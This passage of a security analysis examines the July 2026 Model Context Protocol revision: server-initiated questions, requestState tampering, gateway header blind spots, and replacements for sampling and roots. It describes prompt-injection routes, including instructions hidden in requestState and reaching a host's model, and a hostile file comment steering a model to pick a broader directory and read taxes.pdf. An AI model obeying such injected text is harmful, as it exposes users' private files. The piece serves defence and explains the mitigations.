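A companion proposal, Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests* (SEP-2260), requires every elicitation, sampling or roots request to be associated with a request from the client. With multi round-trip requests, the message format largely enforces this rule, because a server can ask for input only when responding to a client's call. Zavodchik and colleagues at Akamai count unsolicited prompts from servers among the risks that the revision eliminates.

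A malicious server may still be able to get around this if the client also accepts the 2025 revisions. The server can advertise support for only those revisions and probably regain its earlier ability to interrupt. A host can prevent this by refusing older revisions, but it then loses access to every legitimate server whose developers have not updated it.

The other way uses resource subscriptions. When a server reports that a resource has changed, the client reads it again, and the server may respond to that read with a question. If the host rereads resources automatically, the server can question an idle user by announcing a change. The host can stop this by declining questions that come from reads the user did not start.

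Hostile content in a question is as dangerous as before. The document server could ask Omar for his company password, or return a sampling request with a hidden task like those in the Unit 42 attacks. But the client can show which call led to each question, and a request for a password would look odd under the heading "While running `delete_files`, the document server asks".

### Questions from resources and prompts

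Servers may return `input_required` only in response to `tools/call`, `resources/read` and `prompts/get`, not to list requests. Attaching a document or picking a slash command can therefore produce a form or a sampling request, which has the user's model generate text. A host that requires approval for tool calls but not for reads may have no approval step before a sampling request that arrives in response to a read.

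The official development kits can answer such questions automatically. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the host's developer using the Python kit registers one function each for elicitation, sampling and roots. The kit passes each question to the matching function and repeats the call with the answers until it gets a final result. The code that made the call receives only the final result. The Ruby kit works much the same way, according to its Model Context Protocol documentation.

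The developer's code in those functions determines whether a person sees the question. The Python documentation's example accepts every elicitation request and gives "eu-west-1" as the region, without asking anyone. That is fine for demonstrating a database tool, but in a real host the same function would report the user's consent to any question from any connected server.

Both kits, like the TypeScript kit, stop after ten rounds by default. This limits the tool loops that make sampling expensive, but a server can still put several sampling requests in each round. With five per round, it could get 50 answers from a single tool call, then start again at the next call. Körbächer warns that the protocol itself sets no limit. A Python developer can turn off the automatic loop and inspect each round, which is a good place to count requests and tokens.

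### What a gateway can see

Many companies send their MCP traffic through a gateway that decides which requests to allow. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement presents two new HTTP headers, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`, as a way for gateways to do this without reading the message. Under the Model Context Protocol proposal for these headers, the client copies both values from its own request. When Omar's client calls the deletion tool, the headers contain `tools/call` and `delete_files`, both on his first request and on the second, which carries his answer.

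The server's question appears in neither header, because the headers describe the client's requests and the question is in the body of a response. If the company tries to forbid sampling by having its gateway block the method `sampling/createMessage`, a rule that checks only headers will never match on a connection that uses the July revision. The gateway has to open each response, look for `input_required`, and check the method of every question inside. The NSA cautions that security proxies designed for MCP are still limited and immature, so a company should test whether its own product checks responses this way. It should also turn sampling off in the hosts, where the client can refuse the request.

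Zavodchik and colleagues describe a different problem with the headers. An attacker could put one method in the header and another in the body, so that the gateway approves a harmless request and the server carries out a harmful one. Servers that process the body MUST reject such mismatches. That rule doesn't help with a hidden question, because the header on Omar's request is accurate.

### When the client is the attacker

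The server sends its state to the client in `requestState` and later acts on what the client sends back. The client itself may be the attacker, for example a modified program run by one of the server's users. Clients MUST return the string unchanged and MUST NOT inspect it, but a malicious client can ignore both rules, so the server MUST treat the returned string as attacker-controlled input.

In an example from Körbächer, the notes contain a step number and a list of three files to delete. The client changes step 1 to step 2, which skips the confirmation, and replaces the three files with a system file. Omar could similarly replace one of the reports in the notes with `payroll-2026`, a file he has no right to delete. This would work if the server relied in the second round on the permission check it made in the first. Encoding the notes in Base64 does not prevent this, because anyone can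 decode the text, change it and encode it again.

A message authentication code (MAC) does prevent it. The server computes a short code from the notes and a secret key, and attaches it to the notes. When the notes come back, the server recomputes the code and compares the two. If Omar changes a file name, the correct code changes too, and he cannot compute the new one without the key, so the server rejects the altered list.

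The code proves only that the server once wrote these notes. Omar can still misuse genuine ones:

| What Omar's client sends | Why it gets past the MAC | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes the server wrote for Rita in accounts, which Omar found in a log | They are unaltered | User binding: the protected notes name Rita, and the server compares her with the account making the request |
| His own notes from last month, when he still had access to payroll files | They are unaltered and name him | Expiry: the notes contain a time limit, such as ten minutes |
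| Notes he used two minutes ago, to delete a report that a colleague has since restored | They are unaltered, name him and are still fresh | Single use: the server keeps a record of notes it has already accepted |
| Fresh notes from the three reports, attached to a call that names `payroll-2026` | He changed the call and left the notes alone | Request binding: the notes contain a hash of the original file names |

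The last attack is easy to overlook. Körbächer advises developers to omit from the notes anything the client will send again, which keeps the notes short. The file names are then only in the call's arguments, which the MAC does not cover. Checking permissions again in the second round would protect the payroll file in all these cases, even if one of the other checks were missing. It would not stop Omar from deleting the restored report again, because he has permission to delete it.

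Single use matters more for payments than for deletions, since each repetition could cost money. Repetition can also happen by accident, because the July 2026 Model Context Protocol changelog requires a client whose connection breaks before the result arrives to send the request again with a new request ID. NSA analysts note that MCP does not ensure that repeating an operation is harmless, so a payment server needs a record of completed payments even if all its users are honest.

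A MAC doesn't hide the notes from the client or anyone who reads its logs, whereas authenticated encryption hides them and detects changes. Körbächer also warns against turning the returned text into live program objects before checking it, because an attacker might use this to run code on the server.

These checks protect the server and its other users from a dishonest client. None of them shows that Omar agreed to the deletion, because his client writes the answer and can report "accept" without asking him.

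### How strict the rules are

Under the final rules, a server MUST protect the notes against tampering if they affect permissions, access to data or the program's decisions. It may skip this only if the worst tampering can do is make the request fail. If the server should accept certain notes only once, it MUST enforce this itself. The checks on the user, the time and the original request are recommended (SHOULD).

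The May 2026 text of SEP-2322 recommended but did not require encryption where tampering was a concern, and it required servers to tie any user-specific data to that user. The final version is therefore stricter about altered notes but more lenient about stolen ones. The proposal's example contained notes in Base64 that decode to the user's earlier answer, "Duplicate". The specification's example now has a placeholder for protected notes.

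Zavodchik and colleagues criticise the specification for instructing developers to verify the notes without defining a standard method. The Python kit handles much of this verification. By default it encrypts the notes and ties them to the user, the original request and the exact question, with a ten-minute limit for each round. It returns the same error message for every failed check, so an attacker cannot learn which one failed.

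The Python kit's protection has gaps. Its check on the user does nothing if users log in through a separate proxy, unless the developer supplies their identity. Developers who use the lower-level interface have to switch the protection on, and the kit does not automatically check for single use.

Clients also have to be careful with the notes, which Körbächer warns ordinary software may copy into logs or the record of a conversation. If a host put the whole result into its model's context, a malicious server could hide an instruction in `requestState`, where no preview of the question would show it. The host can prevent this by removing the field before passing the result to the model.

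### Why sampling and roots are going

In April 2026, Van Gent proposed in SEP-2577 to deprecate sampling, roots and logging, after core contributors had identified them at a meeting as having the "weakest adoption-to-complexity ratio". Few clients supported sampling, although it dated from the first revision. A correct implementation required human approval, model selection, security checks and, since November 2025, tool loops. Few clients offered roots, few servers relied on them, and servers did not have to respect the listed roots. Van Gent also argued that other methods could replace both features.

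Security appears later in the proposal, as a benefit. Van Gent calls sampling the most security-sensitive of the three features because it lets attackers inject prompts and extract data. The maintainers' deprecation policy allows them to retire a feature if it has a security risk that they cannot reduce in place, or if hardly anyone uses it and it takes a lot of work to maintain. Van Gent's argument is much closer to the second ground, so the deprecation is not a finding that sampling cannot be made safe.

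Low adoption is a weaker reason for deprecating sampling than it looks. Roth and McCaffrey blamed low adoption partly on the difficulty of keeping connections open, but the July revision that deprecated sampling also removed that difficulty, which made sampling easier to offer. Elicitation had the same problem, and some companies now plan to add elicitation. The release announcement quotes Supabase, a database company, which wants its server to ask users for confirmation before it runs a query that deletes data. Van Gent's argument from complexity still holds, because multi round-trip requests don't simplify approval dialogs or tool loops.

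### Servers that call a model provider directly

Van Gent concludes that deprecation introduces "no new security concerns". This is true of the deprecation notice, which does not change how sampling and roots work, but less true of the replacements. The recommended replacement for sampling is for the server to call a model provider's API directly.

If Nadia's summarising server switches from sampling to calling a model directly, her host receives only the summary and can no longer review the prompt or choose the model. If her company allows staff to use only one provider, the host can no longer enforce that rule for this server.

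Losing the host's checks mainly affects people who use honest servers, since a malicious server could always send Nadia's code anywhere. If her file contains a stranger's hostile comment, the comment can still mislead the server's model, and her host can no longer scan the prompt or isolate the model call. The NSA recommends treating each program's output as untrusted input to the next, so the host should still scan the server's summary before its own model reads it.

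The server also needs an API key, which someone could steal. If the server runs on Nadia's computer, she may have to create the key herself and store it in a settings file. A server that asks her for the key should use URL mode, which some clients don't support.

A local server that uses sampling can run in a container without a network connection, but one that calls a model provider directly needs internet access. The NSA recommends an outgoing proxy that allows only specific addresses. This is much safer than open access, but a malicious server could still send stolen files to an attacker's account with the same provider, because a proxy that checks only the address would let them through.

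On the other hand, a host that drops sampling avoids its costs and data exposure. Those gains probably outweigh the loss of visibility for someone who connects to many unfamiliar servers, but a company that runs only servers it has reviewed may be worse off.

### Directories chosen by the model

The Model Context Protocol maintainers' list, *Deprecated Features*, suggests replacing roots with tool parameters, resource URIs or server configuration. The choice affects security because the host supplied the list of roots, whereas the model normally writes a tool's arguments.

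Suppose the developer of Ana's filesystem server replaces roots with a `directory` argument, and the server allows only paths inside that directory. The model usually enters `/home/ana/project`. Then a hostile comment in one of her files instructs the model to enter `/home/ana` and read `taxes.pdf`. The server resolves every symbolic link, compares whole path components, and correctly finds that the file is inside the directory. The check doesn't protect the file because the attacker chose both the directory and the path.

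| Replacement for roots | Who normally chooses the path | Can injected text change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool argument | The model | Yes |
| Resource URI | The user, the host or the model | Yes, if the model chooses |
| Server configuration | The user or an administrator, before the server starts | No, unless a tool can edit the settings |

A tool argument does have the advantage that Ana may see it. Some hosts share roots without asking, but if her host shows each tool call for approval, she has a chance to notice `/home/ana`. This helps only if she reads the dialog and hasn't given the tool blanket approval.

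Server configuration is the safest replacement for anything that serves as a limit. The reference filesystem server will probably become safer without roots, which can currently override its command-line directories. The drawback is that changing the limit requires restarting the server. A developer can restart it less often by setting a broad limit in the configuration and letting a tool argument pick a folder inside it.

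The NSA recommends checking every input against the setting in which the server will use it. In its example, an attacker manipulates a calculator's `context` parameter to reach files, while the sum itself looks valid. Paths need the same check, because a well-formed path may still be one the user never meant to open.

### What the NSA's guidance covers

The NSA (2026) released its guidance on 20 May, two months before the new revision. The guidance refers to the November 2025 specification. It does not name sampling, elicitation or roots, but its warning about servers that send requests to clients describes all three. The July revision narrows the attack paths that concerned the NSA by reversing the direction of the messages, but a server can still get a client to question its user or run its model.

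The NSA also recommends that MCP messages carry an expiry time and protection against replay, and that each request be cryptographically tied to its time and context. The rules for `requestState` apply the same principle, but only to the server's notes and mostly as recommendations. The revision doesn't require such protection for ordinary tool calls.

### Timetable and current support

The earliest the maintainers may remove sampling and roots is in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, and they will decide on the actual removal when they prepare a release. They will remove the `includeContext` values that request other context either before sampling or with it. The maintainers can restore a deprecated feature through the same approval process.

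Van Gent proposed a longer transition, in which every revision released within the first year would include the features and support them for a year after its own release. A revision published in June 2027, for example, would support sampling until June 2028. The plan depended on a separate support policy. But Model Context Protocol's *Spec feature lifecycle and deprecation* reports that large companies have opposed endless support for old versions, calling it "corrosive tech debt".

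The TypeScript, Python, Go and C# SDKs supported the new revision from its first day, and the Rust SDK had a beta version. Support in finished products is harder to measure. Van Gent refers to a table of clients on the protocol's website but gives no count or percentage. VS Code supports sampling, while Claude Desktop and Cursor lacked it in mid-2025.

The Python kit still included sampling and roots in September 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* page explains that the old methods work on connections that use the 2025 revisions. On a connection that uses the July 2026 revision, a server that calls the old sampling method gets an error. But the server can still put the request inside an `input_required` result, and the client passes it to the same function as before. A developer who tests only the old method might wrongly conclude that sampling is off.

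The Python page recommends this route as the replacement for the old method, while the specification recommends calling a provider directly. Servers may therefore keep using sampling in its new form for some time. The kit issues a warning when deprecated methods run, but the warning goes to developers, not the host's users. A host's developer can disable sampling now by removing the function that answers it and no longer declaring the capability. Waiting for 2027 may not be enough, because the deprecation policy does not require a development kit to drop a feature when the specification does.
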